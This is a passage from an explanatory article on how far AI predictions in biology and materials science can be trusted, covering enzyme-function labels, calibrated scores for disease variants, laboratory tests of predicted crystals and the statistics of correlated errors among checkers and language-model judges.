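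The repeated codes suggest that the program defaulted to common answers. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a type of enzyme that bacteria use to sense their surroundings. None of the 12 resembled a known histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that 8 of them do something else. The curators inferred many of the errors from the protein's family, not from a direct test, so some of the 126 judgements could be mistaken. But counting only the 119 predictions that conflict with published evidence still gives an error rate of 26 percent.

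The drop from 97 percent to 37 percent comes from a difference between the test proteins and the unknown proteins of *E. coli*. Kim and colleagues chose their test sequences at random from the same collection as the training sequences, so the test measured how well the program reproduced labels for familiar kinds of enzyme. The unknown proteins are unknown partly because they don't closely resemble anything well understood. Some aren't enzymes at all, although every protein in the training set was. The checked proteins weren't representative of the unknown ones, so the test result didn't apply to them.

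### When the laboratory test needs checking too

Kim and colleagues had also tested three of the predictions in the laboratory. They chose the proteins at random, one from each of three enzyme classes, among those that another program had predicted would dissolve well. All three carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube. Three successes are weak evidence about hundreds of other predictions, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accept only one of the three.

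They agree with the prediction for YgfF. They consider YjdM uncertain, because earlier work suggested that *E. coli* lacks the predicted activity, and in most other bacteria the gene isn't near the genes for the same chemical pathway. They reject the prediction for YciO, even though Kim and colleagues had measured more activity than earlier researchers had reported for the corresponding enzyme of another bacterium. *E. coli* already has an enzyme for this reaction, TsaC, which is about 20,000 times faster than YciO under similar conditions. Experiments in living cells also showed that YciO doesn't serve the same function as TsaC. YciO may have kept a trace of the activity from their common ancestor.

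A test-tube experiment shows that a protein can carry out a reaction, but the database entry is supposed to describe what the protein does in the cell, which may be different.

The program's own score didn't help here. YciO scored 0.91, and the other two proteins scored 0.63 and 0.61. Kim and colleagues had set a cutoff for each EC number that balanced missed functions against wrong ones, which is sensible for comparing programs but doesn't make the score a probability. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found a more promising signal by estimating how much each amino acid contributed to a prediction. A few amino acids, often ones known to matter for the reaction, stood out in correct predictions, but hardly any did in wrong ones. This signal needs to be tested on other proteins before anyone can use it as a confidence score.

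### How clinical geneticists use mutation scores

A missense variant is a mutation that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) report in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* that about 90 percent of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their medical significance, are of uncertain significance. Programs such as REVEL and AlphaMissense, which builds on AlphaFold, can score almost any of them.

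Clinical geneticists use such a score as only one part of the evidence for a diagnosis. They convert it into points and add points from other evidence, such as laboratory experiments, the patient's symptoms and whether relatives with the variant have the disease. Evidence that a variant is harmful earns 1 point if it is rated "supporting", 2 if moderate, 4 if strong and 8 if very strong. Evidence that it is harmless earns negative points. Under the scheme that Mayo Clinic (2026) teaches, a variant with 6 to 9 points is "likely pathogenic", meaning it probably causes disease, and one with 10 or more is "pathogenic". A variant with 0 to 5 points is classed as uncertain.

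Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, worked out how many points a score deserves. They first estimated that 4.41 percent of rare missense variants in disease genes are harmful. Then they collected 11,834 variants that laboratories had already classified, leaving out any they knew the programs had been trained on. For each score, they looked at a narrow band around it and calculated the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common scores in that band are among harmful variants than among harmless ones. This ratio multiplies the odds that a variant is harmful:

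odds after the score = likelihood ratio × 0.0441 / (1 − 0.0441).

Strong evidence requires a likelihood ratio of at least 33.5. A ratio of 33.5 raises the odds that a variant is pathogenic from 0.046 to about 1.55, a probability of 61 percent. Each point of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.4, so 6 points bring the probability to 90 percent, the minimum for "likely pathogenic". Pejaver and colleagues judged each band of scores separately, so their thresholds limit the local false discovery rate rather than the average rate over all high scores.

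Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, used the same method for AlphaMissense. The table gives their thresholds along with those for REVEL. The probabilities follow from the formula and apply to the weakest score in each band:

| Points | Probability that the variant is harmful | AlphaMissense score | REVEL score |
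|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 61 percent | 0.990 or more | 0.932 or more |
| +3 | 39 percent | 0.972 to 0.989 | 0.879 to 0.931 |
| +2 | 21 percent | 0.906 to 0.971 | 0.773 to 0.878 |
| +1 | 10 percent | 0.792 to 0.905 | 0.644 to 0.772 |
| 0 | no evidence either way | 0.170 to 0.791 | 0.291 to 0.643 |
| −1 | 1.9 percent | 0.100 to 0.169 | 0.184 to 0.290 |
| −2 | 0.8 percent | 0.071 to 0.099 | 0.053 to 0.183 |
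| −3 | 0.3 percent | 0.070 or less | 0.017 to 0.052 |
| −4 | 0.1 percent | not reached | 0.016 or less |

A score of 0.564, the threshold AlphaMissense's developers had recommended for harmful variants, earns no points. Even the highest scores earn only 4, so the variant remains uncertain unless other evidence adds at least 2 more. Bergquist and colleagues think it unfair to criticize the programs for this, since no other single kind of evidence can classify a variant either, except evidence that it is too common in the population to cause a rare disease.

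Pejaver and colleagues also recommend rules against counting evidence twice. A laboratory should choose one program before seeing any results, because someone who consults several can pick the most striking score. Agreement between programs is weak support, since many use the same information. When three popular older programs all labelled a variant harmful at their default thresholds, the combination didn't qualify as supporting evidence.

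The limit of 4 points matters because every patient has many variants. Stenton (2024) examined the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases, who had a median of about 75 rare missense variants in known disease genes. Typically, one of these reached the strong level. A doctor who treated that score as a diagnosis would name a cause for a large share of patients, whether or not it was the right one.

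A score can go further towards declaring a variant harmless. The points scheme calls a variant "likely benign" at −1, which a single low score can supply. One point is enough because more than 95 percent of these variants are harmless to begin with. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues had laboratories try out a draft of the next standard, which is not yet for clinical use. All 26 classifications of one missense variant came out as "likely benign" on predictive data alone, worth −1 point, but 42 percent of the curators disagreed with the result. Another variant reached "likely pathogenic" with 8 points from predictive data, a category that may cover more than a program's score.

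### One threshold for every gene

The calibration depends on the assumed base rate. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (2025) assumes that 10 percent of variants are harmful, a figure that others have used for patients referred for testing. At that base rate, strong evidence requires a likelihood ratio of only 18.7, which gives a 68 percent probability that a variant is harmful. If the true base rate is 4.41 percent, the same ratio gives 46 percent, so the variant is more likely to be harmless.

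The base rate also varies between genes. Chen and colleagues estimated it for 648 genes and got values from almost 0 to 32 percent. They then recalibrated the programs separately for each gene that had enough classified variants. For *MSH2*, a gene in which harmful mutations raise the risk of bowel cancer, the general REVEL thresholds gave evidence in the right direction for 53 percent of known variants. Thresholds set for that gene raised this to 93 percent.

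Gene-specific thresholds for REVEL did at least as well as the general ones in only 75 of 101 genes, and the advantage for AlphaMissense was too small to rule out chance. Only 132 genes, about 3 percent of known disease genes, had enough data for the method. For other genes, Chen and colleagues pooled variants from similar parts of different proteins.

The choice of score cutoffs can change the evidence for a particular patient. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* (2025) finds that AlphaMissense works well for *BRCA1*, a gene associated with breast cancer, if scores of 0.65 or lower count as evidence of harmlessness and scores of 0.75 or higher count as evidence of harm. A *BRCA1* variant that scores 0.5 would count as evidence of harmlessness under these cutoffs, but would not count as evidence either way under the general ones.

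### Calibration, population and use

| Prediction | What the score estimates | Cases behind it | Use that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure (AlphaFold) | Local agreement with an experimental structure | Proteins whose structures were known | Starting models for experiments, and comparisons that tolerate small errors |
| Function (DeepECtransformer) | No tested probability | Known enzymes, labelled mostly by software | Suggestions for curators to check |
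| Mutation (AlphaMissense, REVEL) | Probability of harm, once calibrated with a base rate | Classified variants in disease genes | One item of evidence about a patient's variant |

AlphaFold's confidence score comes closest to replacing an experiment, but only for some purposes. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that related proteins often differ by 2 or 3 Å, so an error of about 1 Å hardly matters to a biologist tracing how they evolved. The same error can matter a great deal to a chemist trying to fit a drug into a protein. The mutation scores are much less certain in individual cases, but people can use them responsibly because the calibration quantifies that uncertainty and the points scheme limits its effect.

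Developers could calibrate the function scores in a similar way, using the 453 curated judgements as labels to find out whether any cutoff gives an acceptable error rate for unknown *E. coli* proteins. A less studied organism would need its own labels, and curators would have much less published evidence to judge by.

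## How many predicted materials turn out to exist?

A laboratory can check a predicted crystal by combining the elements and seeing what forms, which seems easier than checking a protein's function. In published tests, success rates have ranged from zero to almost 100%. Much of the difference comes from which predictions the chemists chose to test and what they counted as a success.

### What "stable" means

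In GNoME and the public databases of predicted materials, a crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same elements has a lower calculated energy. Suppose elements A and B form two known compounds, A₃B, with an energy of −200 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom relative to the pure elements, and AB₃, with −300. An equal mixture of the two contains as much A as B and averages −250 meV per atom. A program then proposes a crystal with the formula AB. If its energy is −280, it lies 30 meV below the mixture and is stable. If its energy is −240, it lies 10 meV above the mixture and could release energy by breaking down into the two compounds.

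The *convex hull* is the line through the lowest-energy compounds on a graph of energy against composition. Stable crystals lie on it and all others lie above it.

The verdict depends on which competing materials are on record. If someone later finds another form of AB with an energy of −290, the crystal at −280 is no longer on the hull. Merchant and colleagues expect that later discoveries could displace some of GNoME's crystals this way. Small errors can also change the verdict. GNoME's networks typically differ by 11 meV per atom from density functional theory, which is itself an approximation. When the group used a more accurate version of that theory, 84 percent of the new crystals with two or three elements remained stable.

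Three large public databases, the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) and Alexandria, each list roughly 100,000 predicted stable compounds, according to Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. Of 31 compounds that the group looked up in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge, the values in OQMD and Alexandria differ by about 100 meV per atom, so at least one is wrong.

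The calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero and that each site in the crystal's repeating pattern holds one particular element. In real crystals, similar elements often share a set of sites at random, which crystallographers call *disorder*. Heat favours disorder. At 1,000 °C, random mixing of two elements in equal amounts lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per shared site. If half of the atoms are on shared sites, that is 38 meV per atom, more than the margin by which many predicted crystals qualify as stable. A crystal can therefore be on the hull and still not form, because a disordered version is favoured at the temperature chemists use to make it.

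### Stable, makeable, made and new

Announcements of predicted materials often run together four claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Stable | A calculation that puts the crystal on the hull |
| Makeable | A route by which a laboratory can produce it |
| Made | Measurements on a sample that fit the predicted structure better than the alternatives |
| New | A search showing that nobody had reported it before, even in a disordered form |

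A material can be made even if it is not stable. Diamond, for example, exists even though it has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure. In *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025) use "discovery" only for materials that a laboratory has made and call predictions "candidates".

Some programs try to predict which crystals can be made. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, trained one on structures that laboratories had made and others that they had not made so far. They applied it to 554,054 GNoME candidates, a larger set than the 381,000 because it includes crystals up to 1 meV above the hull. The program selected 92,310, or 17 percent. That figure is not an estimate of how many can be made, because the program selected only 11 of the 17 candidates that laboratories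 had recently made, and its false positive rate is unknown, since chemists have no list of crystals that are impossible to make.

### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its software proposes recipes based on published ones, and robots mix and heat the powders. The laboratory then records the product's X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged, and other programs use it to identify the compounds present. The paper reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, lay on the hull or less than 10 meV above it, and had been cross-checked against data from Google DeepMind.

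Just over three months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the compounds was new. They examined 43 products, including some partial successes and two that had needed human help. They found a problem with 35 of the 36 that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. For 24 of the 36, a disordered version was already known and nothing in the data showed the predicted order. In 18 cases the fitted model matched the diffraction pattern very poorly, and in 8 the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted. Three compounds were correctly identified but already on record.

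One example is Mg₃NiO₄. It was predicted to have magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which would produce extra peaks in the diffraction pattern, but these are missing. The atomic spacing almost exactly matches that expected for magnesium oxide with a quarter of its magnesium randomly replaced by nickel, a mixture that chemists have studied for many years. Five other products are related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Chemists had described disordered versions of these five in the 1980s.

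Leeman and colleagues object to looking only for evidence in favour of the target. They argue that anyone who claims a new material must also show that known compounds can't explain the measurements equally well.

The A-Lab team replied with an *Author Correction* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2026). They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They upheld 36 and found 4 inconclusive, for a success rate of 63 percent across 57 targets. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. In the corrected paper, they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success and acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. A summary line in the PubMed Central copy still gives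 the original figures of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

The correction withdraws the claim of novelty, and a separate check also counts against it. In *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, Widdowson and Kurlin (2025) used an automated search to compare all 43 products with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of experimentally determined structures. Within seconds, the search found a close geometric match for every product, although some matches contain different elements.

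Whether the A-Lab made its targets depends largely on whether a disordered product counts. Counting it is reasonable if the question is whether a robot can produce a material of a given composition. But the hull calculation was for the ordered crystal, so a disordered product doesn't confirm that prediction. The two groups also still disagree about how well some of the models fit the measurements. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, while the A-Lab team had the original data but was judging its own work. The 63 percent is a fair summary of how often the laboratory got roughly what it was aiming for, but not of how often predictions of new materials succeed.

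The same problem can affect any search that compares its results only with ordered crystals. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) points out that such a search will label an ordered version of a known disordered compound as new, which inflates the discovery rate. MatterGen, a program that generates crystal structures, proposed TaCr₂O₆, and chemists made a disordered form of it to validate the program. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, other chemists had made that form in 1971. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites this case as a sign that disorder remains difficult for such programs.

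A failed synthesis is weak evidence that a predicted material can't be made. The A-Lab team attributed 11 of its 17 failures to slow reactions, and two of the failed targets formed after someone reground the powders by hand and heated them to a higher temperature.

### A test of 34 predictions

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 three-element compounds that at least one of the three public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, examined the products with X-rays, and held eight samples at 1,000 °C for a week to let the atoms settle. Unlike the A-Lab team, they did not count disordered versions as successes.

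| What formed | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| An ordered structure that at least one database puts on the hull | 6 |
| Another ordered structure, 8 or 32 meV per atom above the predicted one | 2 |
| A disordered relative of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several separate compounds | 11 |
| Something unidentified, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Eight of the 34 (24 percent) therefore formed as predicted or nearly so, but other chemists had already reported three of them. The group had tried to exclude known compounds and found those three reports only in a later, more thorough search. One of the three was already in the ICSD, but the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical". Of the other five, YAl₃Cu₂ closely resembles a known compound, and a 1974 paper had listed YCoSi₃ without giving its structure. That leaves GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si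 as new by the strictest standard.

Disorder was a common cause of failure. The group used a program, already described by Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's formula alone. The program gave 14 of the 34 compounds a probability above 50 percent. None of the 14 formed as predicted, and in 9 cases a disordered relative formed instead. Of the other 20, 8 formed.

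The result for the 14 is slightly uncertain because, in three of the nine disordered cases, the ordered and disordered models fit the X-ray data equally well. Two of these compounds contain iron and cobalt, which are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost identically. If all three are ordered, 3 of the 14 formed as predicted, and the total rises from 8 to 11 of 34.

The group had drawn its targets from three lists, with very different results:

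| List | Tried | Formed | Formed but already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element combinations with no known three-element compound | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Element combinations with exactly one known three-element compound | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Compounds from Alexandria with a predicted chance of disorder below 20 percent | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The last list is encouraging because the group screened it for disorder before making anything. However, it contains all three successes that turned out to be known already, and only two of its other five compounds formed.

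### Why a filter found afterwards needs a fresh test

After seeing the results, Di Gianluca and colleagues looked for properties that separated the successes from the failures. They settled on three: a chance of disorder below 20 percent, an energy below the OQMD hull, and dynamic stability. A structure is dynamically stable if its calculated vibrations show no tendency to distort it into a different structure. Eight of the 11 targets that meet all three conditions formed, and none of the other 23 targets did.

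This is unlikely to be pure luck. If someone picked 11 of the 34 compounds at random, the chance of including all eight successes would be about 1 in 110,000. Each condition also has a physical rationale. But the success rate for new compounds will probably be lower than 8 in 11, or 73 percent, because the group chose the conditions knowing which compounds had formed. With enough properties and cutoffs to choose from, an analyst can usually find a combination that fits a small set of results better than it will fit new ones.

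The choice of database can change which compounds pass the filter. ScCrC₂ formed, and it lies below the hull in OQMD but about 26 meV above it in both the Materials Project and Alexandria. The same filter would have rejected it using either of those databases. The disorder program may also have had an unfair advantage with known compounds, because its developers trained it on the ICSD. It could have learned from that data that YSnCu, one of the eight successes, is ordered.

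A fair test would fix the three conditions first and then apply them to compounds that nobody has tried to make. It should include some compounds that the filter rejects, to find out how many good candidates it throws away. Di Gianluca and colleagues call for tests on many more targets and consider the strongest tests to be those on compositions that nobody has examined.

### Fifteen out of 16, and none out of 15

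Two earlier series had far more extreme results. In *Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds* (2015), Gautier, Zhang and colleagues studied one chemical family, compounds of three elements in equal amounts with 18 outer electrons between them. Chemists had already made 83 of the 483 possible members, and the group calculated that 54 of the other 400 should be stable. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' review of earlier work, the group tried to make 16 of these, and 15 formed in the predicted structure. According to the same review, Narayan and colleagues (2016) tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, and none formed.

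The difference seems to come mainly from where the two groups looked. Better calculations probably don't explain it, since both groups worked out the hull for each set of elements themselves instead of relying on a public database.

Gautier and colleagues were mostly filling gaps among known compounds. In one group of 27 related formulas, chemists had already made 15, and the calculations showed 11 of the other 12 to be stable. Narayan and colleagues chose combinations of elements with no known three-element compound at all. The ten Florida targets of that kind also failed. Such a gap may mean that nobody has looked, but it may also mean that chemists tried and didn't publish the failure. Gautier and colleagues mention these unreported attempts, which chemists call "dark reactions". The two series therefore started from very different base rates.

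Gautier and colleagues also avoided borderline cases. They began with the two most common structure types and left out many compounds that were only weakly stable. The six products they obtained in pure form lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the median margin of the eight Florida successes. An error of 10 or 20 meV doesn't change the verdict at that distance. Disorder was also less of a concern, since Jakob and colleagues' program puts its probability below 20 percent for 10 of the 15 successful compounds. The result is therefore good evidence for strongly stable predictions in a well-understood family, but little evidence about a database entry barely on the hull.

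Other series fall nearer the low end. Prein's group made seven crystals from its 16 candidates, but Di Gianluca and colleagues report that six of the seven had already been described. Members of the Florida team had also tested 18 superconductors proposed by a generative program (Prakash, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*). Only two were on the hull, and both became disordered alloys.

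Nine of the other 16 conducted electricity without resistance above 4.2 kelvin, but X-rays showed that the samples were mostly disordered alloys or mixtures of simpler compounds. Many of these were already known to superconduct at similar temperatures, so superconductivity in a sample doesn't establish that the predicted crystal formed.

### How many of GNoME's crystals would be disordered?

The most widely repeated estimate is that more than 80 percent of GNoME's crystals would be disordered. Jakob and colleagues produced it with their program, not from laboratory measurements. A University of Bayreuth press release, *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025), repeats the figure without naming GNoME or mentioning the uncertainty described in their paper.

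Jakob and colleagues found disorder in 47 percent of about 220,000 ICSD entries for real materials. They trained their program to recognize formulas in which different elements are likely to share sites. It was right for 90 percent of the known compounds kept out of training, while always answering "ordered" would have been right for 65 percent. The program labelled 84 percent of GNoME's crystals as disordered at a probability cutoff of 50 percent, and 80 percent at a cutoff of 70 percent. For the Materials Project's predictions, the figures were 47 and 39 percent.

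They suggest two reasons why GNoME has the higher share. Many of its crystals contain four or more elements, and the more elements a crystal has, the more likely it is that two of them are similar enough to share a site. GNoME also searched for formulas missing from earlier databases. Those databases had started from ordered compounds, so the remaining formulas may be the ones that tend towards disorder.

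At the stricter cutoff, the program wrongly flags just under 5 percent of known ordered compounds. If the same were true for GNoME, at least 79 percent of its crystals would be disordered. But GNoME's formulas are unlike those in the training data, so Jakob and colleagues attach "a significant degree of uncertainty" to the estimate. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 crystals that Google DeepMind had released and found that only 3.6 percent use a combination of elements that also appears in the ICSD's records since 1980. If the program wrongly flagged half of GNoME's ordered crystals, the true share of disordered ones could be as low as 60 percent.

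Jakob and colleagues checked their program on two small sets of crystals. It flagged 16 of the 23 A-Lab products for which a disordered form was known, and 9 of 10 GNoME crystals that Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri had picked at random and judged to be artificially ordered versions of known structures. Experts already suspected disorder in all of these crystals, so the checks don't measure how often the program flags an ordered one. The Florida test provides a little evidence on that, because all eight compounds that formed had a predicted chance of disorder below 20 percent.

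A disordered crystal is still a real material and may be a new and useful one. Jakob and colleagues note that chemists can use the ordered version to estimate some of its properties. The 80 percent figure therefore means that the exact structures GNoME lists would often not be the ones that form, not that 80 percent of its entries are worthless.

The problem also affects predictions made without AI. Nguyen and colleagues grouped known crystals by structural similarity and checked how many later ones fit those groups. About 61 percent of the crystals that laboratories reported after 2010 did, compared with 36 percent of the GNoME sample and 36 percent of the Materials Project's theoretical entries, many of which come from conventional calculations.

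Nobody has yet tested a random sample of GNoME's crystals in the laboratory. The A-Lab's targets were mostly oxides and phosphates that its team expected to be stable in air, and the Florida targets were three-element compounds suited to arc melting. Neither the 63 percent nor the 24 percent can be applied to GNoME's 381,000 crystals, many of which have four or more elements.

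## Why are shared errors worse than the average error rate suggests?

If most of GNoME's predicted crystals really would be disordered, those predictions are all wrong because the calculation assigns one particular element to each site. Statisticians call errors that tend to occur together *correlated errors*. Errors can be correlated across cases, when one false assumption makes many verdicts wrong, or across checkers, when two people or programs miss the same mistake. An average error rate doesn't show either kind of correlation.

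### One fault, many cases

Suppose a batch has *n* cases, each false with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between errors in any two of them. If *ρ* is 0, learning that one case is false doesn't change the odds for the others. If it is 1, all the cases are true or false together. The expected number of errors is *np* whatever the correlation, but the variance is

variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

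The part before the brackets is the variance for independent errors. The part in brackets accounts for each case varying together with the other *n* − 1.

A batch of 1,000 cases with an error rate of 1 percent should contain 10 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3, so most batches contain between 4 and 16 errors. If the correlation between errors is 0.1, the variance is 100.9 times as large and the standard deviation rises to about 32. Since a batch can't have fewer than zero errors, a spread that large around a mean of 10 means that most batches are nearly clean and a few are very bad. For example, one batch in 11 might contain about 109 errors and the other ten none. Someone who checked every case in a single batch would then probably find no errors and might conclude that the program is perfect.

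Even with a correlation of 0.1, finding one false case raises the probability that any other is false from 1 percent to about 11 percent. The 1,000 cases therefore provide only as much information about the program's error rate as 1,000/100.9, or about ten, independent cases.

Real correlations can be much higher. To train a language model on mathematics, developers often have it write several answers to each problem, and a program called a verifier compares each answer with the known solution. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight answers and found a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's errors within a group. Eight verdicts therefore gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and practically zero for answers with units. If a verifier can't recognize a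 correct answer in an unusual form, it may reject all eight answers written that way, and averaging over them doesn't help. Xin did not separate this effect from that of the problem's difficulty, which the eight answers also share.

### What correlation does to a false discovery rate

The original proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure required the p-values of the false cases to be independent. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher score for one false case must never make high scores elsewhere in the batch less likely. A trial that compares several drugs with the same control group can meet this condition, because every drug looks better if the control patients happen to do badly.

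They showed that for any other kind of dependence, an analyst can keep the guarantee by dividing the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of cases. The lower target can greatly reduce the number of cases accepted. For the ten p-values in the earlier table, the divisor is 2.9 and the procedure accepts one case instead of four, while the Bonferroni correction accepts two. For 10,000 cases the divisor is 9.8, so a target of 5 percent becomes about 0.5 percent.

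The guarantee still covers only the average over many lists. Suppose all 10,000 cases in a batch are false. If the errors are independent, the occasional bad list usually contains only one or two entries. If the errors are so closely linked that all the cases have the same p-value, every bad list contains all 10,000, even though the false discovery rate is the same.

*Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing* (Efron, 2007) examines how correlation affects tests of many cases at once. Even a weak correlation can have a large effect. Suppose 10,000 false cases have normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.1, because a shared disturbance, such as a slight fault in an instrument, pushes them all up or down together. The analyst chooses a cutoff that 1 percent of false cases should exceed and so expects 100 false acceptances. If the disturbance is two standard deviations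 above its average, about 370 false cases exceed the cutoff. If it is two below, only about 9 do. If the list of accepted cases also includes 1,000 true ones, the share of false entries is 27 percent in the first run and 1 percent in the second. The average share over all runs is below 10 percent, but a laboratory has only the list from its own run.

### Checkers that miss the same mistakes

A natural response to an unreliable checker is to add another. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 percent of the errors in a batch. The probability that both miss the same error is

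*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is now the 10 percent miss rate and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. If they are independent, both miss 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.6, they both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 percent. Out of 1,000 false claims, 64 get past the pair instead of 10. The extra checker catches only 36 of the 100 that one checker alone would have let through.

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They used 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification for a missile defence system. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with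 each other. Every program was right on more than 99 percent of a million test inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four student programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied from each other. Keeping checkers apart is therefore not enough to make their errors independent.

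In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, which wrote 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting in groups of three still helped, and more than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, but with independent failures the average group would have failed less than once.

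### How alike are the mistakes of language models?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another set of questions, with up to ten options, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since even models with little in common may choose the same plausible wrong option. But pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs.

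Shared errors distort the results when developers use one model to grade another. The grading model, called a judge, marks a wrong answer correct if it would have made the same mistake. The judges in the study therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

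similarity = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

*A* is the probability that two models give the same answer, and *E* is what that probability would be if the models were just as accurate but answered independently. The group sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. The group also asked nine models to judge free-text answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 71 percent of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 percent to the smaller Qwen's 41 percent.

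Shared errors make a panel of judges worth fewer independent votes than it has members. The usual summary is the *effective number* of judges, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], the same correction that reduced 1,000 cases to ten. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored their answers against the majority opinion of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

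In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better of two answers. They tested ten judges built from five small open models, as well as three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). The strong models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar calculation for 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops.

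| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strong models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. This effective number does not predict accuracy. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than each of its members, while Kohli's panel did no better than its best member on one dataset and clearly worse on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

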